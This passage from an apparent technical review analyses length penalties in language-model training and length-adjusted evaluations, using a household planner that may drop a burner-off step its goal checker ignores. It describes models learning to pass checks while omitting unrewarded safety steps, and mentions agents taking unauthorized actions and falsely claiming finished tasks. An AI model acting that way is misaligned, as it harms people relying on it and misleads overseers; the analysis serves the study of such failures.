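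λ ← λ + η · (average ℓ / B − 1), kept between 0 and a ceiling

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a correct response of 3,000 tokens exceeds the budget by half, so it earns 1 when λ is 0 and 0.5 when λ is 1. The ceiling on λ is B / (ℓcap − B), where B is the budget and ℓcap is the maximum length. It keeps any correct response ahead of a wrong one that stays within budget. For a budget of 2,000 and a maximum length of 4,000, the ceiling is 1. Liu and colleagues had also tried a version that kept rewarding brevity below the budget, and it pushed responses to become extremely short.

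The penalty here applies only to answers over the budget, whether or not they are correct. Once the model reliably stays within the budget, λ falls to zero and training reverts to the plain task reward. The 999-token planner responses that Shi and colleagues measured would fit well within a budget of 2,000.

On four math benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way used 52% fewer tokens than its starting model (2,462 against 5,176) and answered 50.3% of problems correctly, down from 51.1%. Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much reward can be lost by clipping the cost. With these settings, the bound is B / ℓcap, or half the maximum reward. They call the bound conservative, and it gives little practical assurance.

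In their comparison run without a length term, responses still became 33% shorter, probably because training cut off every response at about 4,000 tokens. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) isolates this effect by using a reward with no length term and a training window of the same size. Responses shrank to about the length that dedicated efficiency methods reach, or shorter. A developer can thus apply strong length pressure through the size of the training window, which is not part of the reward formula.

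The shape of the reward below the budget also matters. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) compares a flat reward, which gives the maximum for any output up to 87 tokens, with a triangular one, which rises to its maximum at 87 tokens and then falls. Outputs averaged 94 tokens with the flat reward and 135 with the triangular one. The triangular reward is unusual in this literature because it penalizes outputs for being too short.

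### Penalties that depend on difficulty

Trimming a hard problem's reasoning costs more accuracy than trimming an easy one's, so several methods vary the charge. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, estimate difficulty from the share of the group that passes the check, *s*, and use two weights:

w(easy) = max((s − 0.75) / 0.25, 0)
w(hard) = max((0.25 − s) / 0.25, 0)

The reward is then

reward = accuracy × (1 + (0.2 · w(hard) − 0.2 · w(easy)) · σ(z))

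If all 16 responses are correct, a response of average length earns 0.9 and longer ones earn less. If between a quarter and three quarters are correct, length does not affect the reward. If only two of the 16 are correct, a correct response of average length earns 1.05 and a longer one earns more.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without a length term. The length term shortened responses to grade-school problems from 722 to 168 tokens and lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 90.5%. It shortened responses to competition problems from 2024 by only 8%. The largest percentage cut was on commonsense questions, which were not part of the training. Those responses shrank from 492 to 42 tokens, and accuracy rose slightly.

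The premise that hard problems should get more tokens is disputed. In experiments with three Qwen3 models, *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that length has little effect on accuracy for easy or very hard questions. It matters mainly for questions a model solves some of the time, where accuracy peaks near the model's average length. Training with simple length rewards also produced effects that the premise does not predict.

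For household tasks, the difficulty signal has a flaw that cannot show up in the math benchmarks. Once every pasta plan in the group passes the goal checker, the task counts as easy and the penalty applies at full strength. The checker does not test whether the burner is off, so plans that leave it on still pass and help make the task look easy.

Li, Lou and colleagues' Group Relative Reward Rescaling multiplies the whole task reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

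reward = R × 1 / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄)

where ℓ̄ is the group's average length. With α = 0.5, chosen here for easy arithmetic, a response of half the average length keeps 80% of its reward, one of average length keeps 67%, and one of twice the average keeps 50%. A response with no task reward gains nothing by being short. Because R need not be 0 or 1, the method also works with a reward model's graded scores, where a correctness gate has nothing to test. After 800 steps it scored 88.7% on the MATH subset with 2,405 tokens per response, against 87.2% and 5,788 tokens without a length term. It has no tolerance band, so in a group where every response earns the same R, only length separates them.

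### Charging for actions

An agent acts in steps, and each step may call a web service or move a robot, so tokens are only part of its cost. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DEPO*, reward fewer tokens per step and fewer steps per task. They build on KTO, a form of preference training that labels each example desirable or undesirable and needs no pairs. To the implied score of a desirable run they add

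bonus = α₁ / (average tokens per step) + α₂ / (number of steps)

Undesirable runs get no bonus. With both weights at 3, as in the Llama experiments, a run of ten steps gets 0.30 from the second term and a run of seven gets 0.43. At 35 tokens per step, the first term adds only about 0.09, so the bonus depends mostly on the number of steps.

The bonus may matter less than the way Chen and colleagues chose their data. The bonus is a constant that training cannot change, so it only alters each example's weight in the loss. With their setting of β = 0.2, a bonus of 0.4 changes that weight by less than 1% at the start of training. The data selection favors short runs much more directly. A run could count as desirable only if it earned a high task reward in fewer than seven steps, and runs of more than seven went into the undesirable set. GPT-4.1 mini also shortened the reasoning at each step without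 changing the actions.

Chen and colleagues tested two models on WebShop, a simulated online store, and BabyAI, a grid world with commands such as "pick up the key". Each cell in the table gives the results after plain imitation of good runs, after KTO, and after DEPO.

| Model and test | Success rate | Steps per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, WebShop | 0.47 / 0.48 / 0.50 | 6.4 / 9.0 / 7.8 | 840 / 776 / 633 |
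| Llama-3.1-8B, BabyAI | 0.77 / 0.87 / 0.88 | 13.1 / 10.1 / 9.3 | 836 / 342 / 327 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 0.44 / 0.54 / 0.56 | 6.3 / 8.2 / 7.7 | 1,014 / 886 / 726 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BabyAI | 0.47 / 0.58 / 0.75 | 22.5 / 22.8 / 16.7 | 2,062 / 1,199 / 893 |

DEPO's headline savings are 60.9% of tokens, for Llama on BabyAI compared with imitation, and 26.9% of steps, for Qwen on BabyAI compared with KTO. The token savings hold in every row, but the step savings are less consistent. On WebShop, both models took more steps after DEPO than after plain imitation. The 26.9% also partly reflects fewer failed runs, which tend to take more steps. Among successful runs alone, Qwen's average on BabyAI rose from 5.7 steps with KTO to 7.0 with DEPO.

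Neither test includes a stove or scores the state in which the agent leaves its environment. DEPO is still the closest to the case in question because it penalizes the number of actions directly, so a planner can't avoid the penalty by shortening its reasoning.

### What developers disclose

Two developers describe in some detail how they handled length in large models that were not household planners. Moonshot AI published the length formula for Kimi k1.5 and the stage at which it applied it. *Ring-Zero* describes trimming the reasoning in the training examples and normalizing the training loss for each response, because long responses otherwise produce larger updates. *Ring-Zero* also finds that penalties in the reward fall short of actively controlling length.

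Most of the other results come from open models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and they can't be used to determine which length terms shaped the commercial models in use today. Even a published reward formula would not identify every source of length pressure, since the cap on response length and the selection of training examples can shorten output on their own.

The table lists what each method charges for. "Whole response" means reasoning and answer together, including any list of actions.

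| Method | Object charged | Gate | Tolerance band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge per token | Whole response | None | None |
| ODIN | Nothing; drops the length head | None | Not applicable |
| Bias Fitting | Nothing; removes score that length predicts | None | Not applicable |
| DPO length regularizer | Whole response | None | None |
| Kimi k1.5 | Whole response | Wrong answers can lose but not gain | None |
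| Arora and Zanette | Whole response | Correct answers only | None |
| Short-RL | Whole response | Correct answers only, while accuracy is stable | 200 tokens above the shortest correct answer |
| LACONIC | Whole response | None; the price adapts to the average length | Everything up to the budget |
| CODA | Whole response | Correct answers, when over 75% of the group pass | None |
| Group Relative Reward Rescaling | Whole response | Charge grows with the task reward | None |
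| DEPO | Action count and tokens per step | Desirable runs only | None |

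## Evaluations that adjust for length

Length also distorts comparisons of trained models, because a judge that favors long answers ranks wordy models too high. Length-controlled evaluation statistically adjusts each model's score for differences in answer length. The adjustment doesn't train the models, but developers use the scores to choose among training runs, so the way it treats useful but lengthy content can affect which model they release.

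### How Length-Controlled AlpacaEval works

AlpacaEval tests how well chat models follow instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the same 805 requests. GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair of answers, presented in random order, by giving the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage, and the baseline scores 50% against itself.

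Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily wordiness changes the win rate. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. This is a formula that predicts the probability of one of two outcomes from a sum of terms:

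P(judge prefers the tested model) = 1 / (1 + e^−(M + L + I))

- M, the model term, measures how good the tested model is relative to the baseline.
- L, the length term, is φ · tanh(d / s), where d is the tested answer's length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is a weight. The tanh function levels off, so extra words matter less once an answer is already much longer.
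- I, the instruction term, allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all 120-plus models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other weights for each model separately, so that a new entry doesn't change old scores. The length weight φ therefore comes from the model's own answers, and is large if the model wins more often on the instructions where it wrote more than the baseline. To get the final score, they set L to zero, as if both answers to every instruction had the same length, and average the predicted probabilities.

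In an invented example, a model has M = −0.4, φ = 1 and no instruction term. If its answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, L is tanh(−1) = −0.76 and the predicted chance of winning is 24%. If it is one standard deviation longer, the chance is 59%. With L set to zero, both become 40%. The adjustment therefore helps models that mostly write short answers and hurts those that mostly write long ones.

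The real leaderboard changed in the same way. A version of GPT-4 that gives short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places, while several preference-trained open models dropped eight places. The baseline model's scores under the concise and detailed prompts moved closer together, to 41.9% and 51.6%.

Dubois and colleagues also compared the resulting ranking of models with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-value for this improvement was 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The Arena's voters may also have favored long answers, and its ranking did not correct for this at the time. The close match is therefore good evidence that the score orders models much as voters do,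 but weaker evidence that it separates length from quality.

### When the extra length is needed

The method assumes that length sways the judge without making the answer better. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a simplifying assumption that whoever uses the score wants a comparison in which both answers are equally long. That is reasonable when the extra length is filler. But the regression's only information about each answer is its length, so, like a reward model trained on comparisons, it cannot distinguish filler from something the user needs.

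Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge compares a planner's plans with a baseline's and considers whether each plan turns off the burner. Plans that turn it off are slightly longer than the baseline's and win 70% of the time. Plans that leave it on are slightly shorter and win 30%. At first the planner turns off the burner in half of its plans, so its win rate is 50%. After more training it does so in 90% of them, and its win rate rises to 66%. The regression can fit both results with M = 0 and a length term of +0.85 for the longer plans and −0.85 for the shorter ones. The length-controlled score is then 50% both before and after the additional training, so it reflects none of the improvement in safety.

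The example exaggerates the effect because only the burner command changes a plan's length. In ordinary answers, length varies for many reasons and four words barely change it, so most of the judge's credit for them would stay in the model term. A larger block of needed content, such as a full set of safety instructions, is more likely to lose credit through the length adjustment.

Dubois and colleagues found an extreme case of this problem when they tried to game their own score. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate of this set was 3.7%, but its length-controlled score was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to length. Adding a mild penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first, lowered the score to 12.2%, still more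 than three times the ordinary win rate.

### AdapAlpaca and the human ratings

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges prefer longer answers mainly because those answers usually contain more information. They divide an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information it contains. Padding did not have the same effect in their tests, where GPT-4's answers pasted three times over lost to the originals more often than they won.

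Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, controls for length by changing the reference answer rather than adjusting the judge's verdicts. GPT-4 wrote five answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares the tested answer with the reference from the same band, and the score is the ordinary win rate.

To check both methods, Hu and colleagues prompted each model to be concise, to be detailed, or to follow a "quality enhancement" prompt that asked for relevant, logical and richly detailed answers. They asked 25 professionals and researchers who work with language models to compare the answers, with five raters for each portion of the test. The table gives win rates in percent for the concise and quality enhancement prompts.

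| Answers | People, usual reference | Length-controlled score | People, reference of similar length | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.81 | 35.16 | 29.56 | 28.44 |
| GPT-4, quality-enhanced | 66.70 | 49.37 | 58.88 | 57.81 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.67 | 25.73 | 7.24 | 6.10 |
| Llama 3 70B, quality-enhanced | 53.48 | 42.59 | 51.63 | 50.89 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.24 | 31.03 | 8.56 | 7.40 |
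| Qwen1.5 72B, quality-enhanced | 46.61 | 40.62 | 43.18 | 44.01 |

The length-controlled score was far above the human win rate for concise answers and well below it for quality-enhanced ones. The unadjusted judge's scores were closer to the human win rates in both cases, at 15.96% and 70.16% for GPT-4.

Part of this gap is expected, because the raters in the second column judged answers at their original lengths, while the length-controlled score estimates which answer would win if the lengths were equal. The fourth column is a fairer standard because people there compared answers of similar length. By that standard, the length-controlled score is only about six points too high for GPT-4's concise answers, but still 18 and 22 points too high for the other two models. People disliked those two models' concise answers even next to a short reference, probably because the answers left out things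 the raters wanted, and the regression attributed much of the loss to length.

Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length after the verdict is unreliable, but one study with one panel of raters supports a narrower conclusion. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, all the instructions are chat requests, and GPT-4 both wrote the references and judged the answers. The prompts also pushed the models toward unusually short or elaborate answers, where any adjustment for length must be largest. The result is compatible with the correlation of 0.98, because a score can rank models well in ordinary use and still overrate a model told to be brief.

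AdapAlpaca also relies on the assumption, acknowledged by its developers, that GPT-4 can write equally good references at every length. GPT-4's answers of 800 to 1,000 words beat the usual reference less often than its answers of 600 to 800 words, so the assumption does not quite hold.

Under AdapAlpaca, the full pasta plan and the version that leaves the burner on would both fall in the lowest length band and be compared with the same reference. The planner would therefore incur no penalty for including the protective step, and whether the step raised the score would depend on whether the judge noticed it.

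AdapAlpaca also gives a rough measure of how much of the gain from preference training is due to length. DPO raised the ordinary win rate of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model by 8.33 points, while its answers grew from 184 to 267 words. Against reference answers of similar length, the gain was 6.96 points, so most of it remained. For the 7-billion-parameter version, about two thirds of the gain remained.

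### Adjustments in use in 2025 and 2026

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, adopted a similar regression for human votes. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site at the time, announced it in August 2024 as "style control". In the method that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe, the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the chatbots gets extra terms for answer length and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The length feature is

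(tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gets 0.02, and an answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gets 0.33, so the same difference in length affects short texts more than long ones. The two protective steps in the pasta plan take about 30 tokens. That difference gives 0.11 when a 150-token plan is compared with a 120-token plan, but less than 0.02 between answers of about 1,000 tokens.

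Length was the strongest of the style effects. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang warn that their analysis is observational and that longer answers may also have more substance. For example, they note that explaining the reasoning behind an answer makes it both longer and better. They hoped to run randomized trials to separate the effects of length and substance.

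Some leaderboards still use the adjustment. LMArena's published ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, includes an example of the style-controlled leaderboard, and the site has tried a similar control for emotional tone. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style affects votes on search answers differently. Scale AI runs a competing ranking based on users' votes, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) lists response length, formatting and loading time among the factors the ranking controls for.

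Health benchmarks use a simpler method, a charge per character. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional grades answers to medical questions against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, gives the formula:

adjusted score = s − c · (ℓ − 2,000)

Here s is the rubric score between 0 and 1, and ℓ is the length of the final answer in characters, excluding the model's reasoning. The rate c is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for a harder set of questions, HealthBench Hard. On a scale of 100, an answer of 3,000 characters loses 2.9 points on HealthBench Professional and 7.8 on HealthBench Hard, while an answer shorter than 2,000 characters gains a little.

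Adjusting for length can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B has an adjusted score of 25.25 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 41.21. According to the report, their answers average about 4,100 and 1,700 characters, respectively. Undoing the adjustment with the formula gives original scores of about 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol. KMed-31B's developers say their preference training and reinforcement learning did not explicitly limit length.

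A rubric can offset the length penalty for needed content. An item worth five points out of 100 offsets the penalty for about 1,700 characters on HealthBench Professional and about 640 on the harder set, so a model gains by including it. If the rubric omits the item, including it only lowers the score. Likewise, a planner under a length penalty lowers its score by adding steps for the burner if the goal condition omits it.

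A third approach estimates the effect of length on scores by experiment. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports scores for ten models on clinical cases. Its developers asked two of the models for concise, default and detailed answers, measured how the score changed with length, and used that slope to adjust every model's result. After the adjustment, Kimi K3 replaced Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro in second place. The developers note that the slope reflects content as well as length, because a model told to be concise also leaves things out.

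Arena's leaderboard for agents, which opened in June 2026, relies on signals from real sessions, such as file downloads, retries and users' signs of disapproval. In October 2026 Arena added an index of agent failures, including unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task. These measure what a system leaves behind more directly than votes on style do, but the sessions take place on computers. None of the evaluations in this section examines a household robot's action list, so they cannot show whether a length adjustment favors planners that omit protective steps, such as turning off the burner.

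### How a score could reach training

An evaluation affects training when developers use it to decide what to keep. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) compared many variants of DPO for chat on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using AlpacaEval both to choose settings and to report the results. One candidate, length normalization, divides DPO's implied score by the number of tokens in the answer. Adding it to plain DPO raised the length-controlled score by 2.39 points and the ordinary win rate by 0.08, and made answers about 10% shorter. The ordinary win rate alone would have given little reason to keep it.

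They kept it, and it was the most important part of their final method. Removing it from the finished combination lowered the length-controlled score by 5.98 points and the ordinary win rate by 5.49. It therefore helped on both measures, although it first looked promising because of the length-controlled score.

Developers can also respond to a length-adjusted score without training. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating models built for HealthBench Professional. Because the benchmark penalizes length, the system's developers wrote a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters into the prompts, and the average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. In their own sample of 525 answers, those under 2,000 characters had the lowest average rubric score, 0.47, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000. They attribute the low score to missed rubric items. The formula's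 bonus for brevity is too small to offset such a loss, since even an empty answer would gain only 0.06, so the rubric kept them from setting a lower target.

Public leaderboards add another incentive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports undisclosed private testing on the Arena and selective reporting of scores, and finds that unequal access to the Arena's data makes it possible to overfit to the ranking. It covers leaderboards in general and doesn't show that anyone trained for the style-controlled version. LMArena's team wrote in October 2024 that developers optimize most language models with a model as judge or a reward model. Building a length correction into that judge would make the adjustment part of training. Dubois and colleagues suggested this as future work, but no source here documents a developer doing it with their regression.

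Any effect of length-adjusted evaluations on household planners is an inference. A developer might choose a chat model partly for its length-adjusted score and then train a planner from it. If that model omits more unrequested content, the planner could start with fewer protective steps, and the KL term would keep it near that starting point. This assumes that brevity in chat carries over to action lists, which none of these studies tested, and that the adjustment favored a model that drops useful content over one that drops filler. Hu and colleagues' ratings make the second assumption possible for very concise answers, but HealthBench's rubric makes it less likely where the rubric lists the useful content.

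## What a length penalty does to a step the goal does not need

How often a planner turns off the burner after training depends partly on how often it did so before, because training with a KL term rescales the starting model's probabilities instead of replacing them. The rescaling follows a simple formula, so we can calculate what a given length penalty should do to a step that earns no reward. The figures below come from applying that formula to invented inputs, and no one has checked them on a planner.

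### Two plans that differ by one step

Take a pasta plan that turns off the burner, and a second plan that is identical except that it lacks this action. The step takes *k* tokens, the developer charges λ per token, and the reward gives the step *v* points for its own sake. The reward of the first plan is then higher than that of the second by v − λk, which may be a negative number. Finished training multiplies each plan's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β), as with DPO, and dividing one plan's probability by the other's cancels everything they share:

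odds of the step after training = odds before training × e^((v − λk)/β)

Suppose the starting planner turns off the burner in 80% of its plans, or odds of 4 to 1. The length penalty for the step, λk, is 0.02 points, for instance 15 tokens at about 0.0013 points each. The reward adds no points for the step, so v = 0, and β is 0.01. The exponent, (v − λk)/β, is therefore −2. Multiplying the odds by e^−2, about 0.135, lowers them to 0.54 to 1, so about 35% of plans turn off the burner. In the table, the penalty stays at 0.02 and the other values vary.

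| Share of plans with the step before training | Reward for the step, v | β | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.05 | 73% |
| 80% | 0 | 0.01 | 35% |
| 80% | 0 | 0.005 | 7% |
| 99% | 0 | 0.01 | 93% |
| 80% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 60% |
| 80% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 80% |
| 80% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 92% |

The step becomes more common when v exceeds λk and rarer when v is less than λk. How much rarer depends on β, so a penalty of 0.02 can't be called large or small without knowing β. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. The starting model matters as much. After the same training, a planner that almost always turned off the burner still does so in 93% of its plans, while one that did so less often falls to 35%.

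Penalties for separate steps add up, so their effects on the odds multiply. If the starting planner closes the tap in 80% of plans and independently turns off the burner in 80%, it does both in 64% of plans. After training with v = 0 and β = 0.01, that share falls to 12%.

The formula is the same for the lid action and the burner step, so if the lid action appears in 80% of the starting plans, it also falls to 35%. Omitting a step that the goal needs lowers the reward by much more than the length penalty does. Under the reward that Shi and colleagues use, a pasta plan that never turns the burner on scores at least 3 points less than one that does, which is 150 times the length penalty.

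### How closely training follows the formula

The formula assumes the optimization is finished, but real training stops well before that. In the strongest of Lamparth and colleagues' runs, the penalty was 8 points per 100 tokens and β was 0.02. Fifteen tokens that added nothing to the reward would have lowered it by 1.2 points, and the formula would cut their odds by a factor of e^60, effectively removing them. Yet the average answer only shrank from 204 tokens without the penalty to 170 with it. Most of the remaining text may have added more reward than the penalty took away, or 600 training steps may have been too few. Both probably contributed, but the average lengths don't show how much each one did.

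Arora and Zanette set β to 0.001 and trained for about 100 steps of 32 problems each, which is roughly one pass through their pool of 3,200. With β that small, even a tiny length penalty would be decisive at the optimum. But with so little training, the result depends more on the size and number of the updates than on β. The same holds for Shi and colleagues, who set β to 0, which turns off the KL term. The formula then removes every step whose length penalty exceeds the reward it adds, however common the step was at the start. Some of the original behavior remains only because training was limited. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

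The formula also assumes that the two plans are alike in every other respect, which isn't true of plans sampled from a real model. A planner that keeps track of which devices are on may also make fewer mistakes elsewhere, so its plans with the burner step would pass the checker more often. The step would then earn an indirect reward, equivalent to a positive v that no one wrote into the formula. The step could also be penalized indirectly if plans that include it also contain long, muddled reasoning.

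Finally, the derivation treats each task separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. A tendency to drop final steps could spread from one task to others. So could a tendency to switch things off, if some training tasks include a goal such as "the stove is off". A few tasks in the larger BEHAVIOR set have goals like this for various devices.

In a related result, Lamparth and colleagues prove in a simplified mathematical setting that the effect of a bias correction depends on the starting model. With the reward model, the correction and β all held fixed, the correction improves the trained model for one starting model, overshoots for another, and pushes a third toward a different bias. A developer who reads only the reward formula can't tell which of these will happen.

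### Charging only the plans that pass

With a correctness gate, a plan that fails the task gains nothing by being short, but a passing plan still loses reward for extra length. For example, Arora and Zanette's reward is accuracy × (1 − α · σ(z)). If α is 0.4 and the lengths of the passing plans in a group have a standard deviation of 40 tokens, a passing plan of average length has z = 0 and earns 0.8. Adding ten tokens, enough for a terse command, raises z to 0.25 and lowers the reward by about 0.025, to 0.775.

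This price isn't fixed, because the formula measures length against the spread of the group:

- If the standard deviation is 400 tokens, as it might be when the responses contain long reasoning, the same ten tokens cost 0.0025.
- If it is 10 tokens, they cost 0.092.

So the length penalty for including a protective step grows as the planner's responses become more alike. In the extreme case, eight passing plans differ only in the burner step, which six of them contain. The plans with the step score 0.744 and those without it score 0.940. The gap is about 0.2 whether the step takes four tokens or forty, because the step is the only thing that makes the plans differ in length.

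Leaving out a step that the goal needs is never worthwhile under this reward, since any passing plan outscores any failing one. Arora and Zanette state the general result as a proposition. If the model can assign any probability to each response, and each prompt has at least one correct response, then the model that maximizes their reward answers every prompt correctly.

The word "correctly" means that a plan passes the checker. For the pasta task, the passing plan with the fewest tokens has seven actions and leaves the tap running and the burner lit. The ideal model in the proposition would write that plan every time, with an accuracy of 100%. The gate compares a plan only with the goal condition, so the penalty applies to both the burner step and the lid step.

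Before training reaches the optimum, a length penalty can remove even steps that the goal needs. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) raises the length coefficient from 0.5 to 1 and then to 2 under two reward designs. It reports that larger coefficients shortened responses faster but also lowered training accuracy faster, with a bigger loss of accuracy for the same reduction in length. Shorter responses were more often correct early in training, so the first cuts reduced accuracy only slightly, but this link weakened later. In Arora and Zanette's experiments, too, the largest penalty shortened responses quickly and reduced accuracy the most.

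When a training method gives every token in a response the same credit, an update can't separate the words that mattered from the words that didn't. If a planner drops "turn on the burner", the plan fails the checker, and later updates restore the step. Dropping "turn off the burner" leads to no such correction if the checker ignores whether the burner is left on. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) finds that accuracy often rises with response length up to a peak, then levels off or declines. A developer who watches that curve would notice when plans became too short to finish the task. With a checker that ignores the burner, though, the curve would look the same whether or not the planner turned it off afterward.

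The way the software turns rewards into updates can matter more than α. Suppose the burner step lowers a plan's reward by 0.025 in the eight-plan example. Arora and Zanette's method subtracts the average reward of the other seven plans from each plan's reward, which gives +0.021 to a plan without the step and −0.007 to a plan with it. The usual practice also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58 whatever the size of the penalty. In this example, that makes the push against the burner step about 80 times stronger. When Arora and Zanette tried this normalization, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply, so they left it out.

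Some rewards also depend on where in the output the extra tokens come. *Correct, Concise and Complete*, an Amazon paper on multistage training for reasoning models, describes a reward that penalizes only the tokens written after the first correct answer. On math problems this discourages needless rechecking. Applied to an action list, it would be harsher on protective steps than a uniform length penalty. In BEHAVIOR's noodle activity, the goal is met as soon as the noodles are cooked. Turning off the burner comes after that, so it would be penalized, while a pointless action with the lid before cooking would not.

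### Keeping the shortest passing plan

The choice of supervised examples can create length pressure before any reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues, for instance, kept only the shortest passing plan for each task in their supervised data. Suppose that 80% of passing plans turn off the burner and that every plan without this step is shorter than every plan with it. The shortest of eight passing samples then includes the step only if all eight do, which has a probability of 0.8^8, or about 17%.

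| Passing samples per task | 80% contain the step | 95% contain the step | 99% contain the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 64% | 90% | 98% |
| 4 | 41% | 81% | 96% |
| 8 | 17% | 66% | 92% |
| 16 | 3% | 44% | 85% |

More samples make the selection stricter. A developer who draws 16 samples instead of 4 gets shorter examples and, on these assumptions, far fewer that turn off the burner. The effect is weaker on hard tasks, because fewer samples pass and so there are fewer to choose from.

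The assumption that plans without the step are always shorter is reasonable if the developer counts actions or if the samples contain little besides the action list, but unrealistic if each response includes reasoning whose length varies for other reasons. If that variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 tokens, and the burner step adds 15, the shortest of eight samples still contains the step about 71% of the time. The 17% figure is therefore close to a worst case.

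Selection and a length penalty can act one after the other. If supervised training reproduces the 17% share exactly, and reinforcement learning then applies the earlier penalty of 0.02 with β = 0.01, the share falls to about 3%. A starting share of 71% falls to about 25%.

A developer can also train on pairs instead of single examples. Arora and Zanette tried both as simple alternatives to their own method. They sampled eight solutions per problem and used the shortest correct one for supervised training. For DPO, they used the shortest correct solution as the preferred answer and the longest correct one as the rejected answer. If a pair were chosen this way from eight pasta plans, under the strict assumption about length, there would be an 83% chance that the preferred plan lacked the burner step and the rejected plan had it. In nearly all the other pairs, both plans would contain the step,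 and in no pair would only the preferred plan contain it.

How much a model learns from such data is uncertain. Arora and Zanette tested three learning rates for each alternative, and only one of the three shortened responses meaningfully. Both alternatives also appeared to do worse than cutting off generation at a token limit. Skewed examples can teach a planner to omit the burner step, but the training may be too weak to pass on the whole skew.

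### When the burner step should survive

A tolerance band exempts any step that fits inside it from the length penalty. Yuan and colleagues use a 200-token band, so a passing response of 200 tokens or fewer is exempt whatever the shortest length is. A planner whose plans are already that short can add the burner step without penalty, as long as the plan stays within 200 tokens.

Near the edge of the band, where the reward drops suddenly, the same step can cost about a quarter of a point. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, uses a rule without this drop. A successful run of *n* tokens earns

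- 1, if n ≤ N
- 1 − α · ln(n / N), if n > N

where N is a free allowance. With invented values of N = 600 and α = 0.1, a step that takes the total from 590 to 605 tokens costs less than 0.001.

*FrogNano* also limits length pressure by filtering the groups it trains on. Before each update, the training software discards groups in which every attempt earned the same task reward, before applying the length penalty. If all the pasta plans in a group passed, the planner would learn nothing from that group about length. Shi and colleagues use a similar filter but apply it to the total reward, which includes the length term. Their training therefore keeps groups of passing plans with different length rewards, and the rewards within such a group differ only because of length and format.

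Charging only for reasoning leaves the action list free. *SAFE-QAQ* (2026), a system that detects fraud in phone calls, works this way. Its developers first keep the correct response with the shortest reasoning, then penalize reasoning tokens above a threshold. The penalty is

−P · ln(E + 10) / ln(1000)

where E is the number of tokens above the threshold and P is the maximum penalty, which applies from 990 excess tokens onward. A response below the threshold still loses a third of P, but every such response loses the same amount, so nothing pushes it to become shorter. In a planner, the burner command would cost nothing under this rule, though the planner could still lose the reasoning that leads to it.

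A reward model that rewards safety can also protect the step, and a small reward may be enough. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, if judges prefer the plan that turns the burner off in only 51% of comparisons, the step earns 0.04 points, twice the penalty in the first example. With Lamparth and colleagues' strongest penalty, the step loses 1.2 points, and judges would have to prefer the plan that includes it in 77% of comparisons to offset the penalty. These figures assume that the reward model has learned the judges' preference accurately.

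A length penalty is least likely to remove the step when a later action depends on it. If the action rules don't allow the robot to lift the pot until the burner is off, a plan that omits turning off the burner (action 9) produces an error at action 10. Under Shi and colleagues' reward, that plan loses a point and no longer counts as a strict pass, so it can't earn the length reward.

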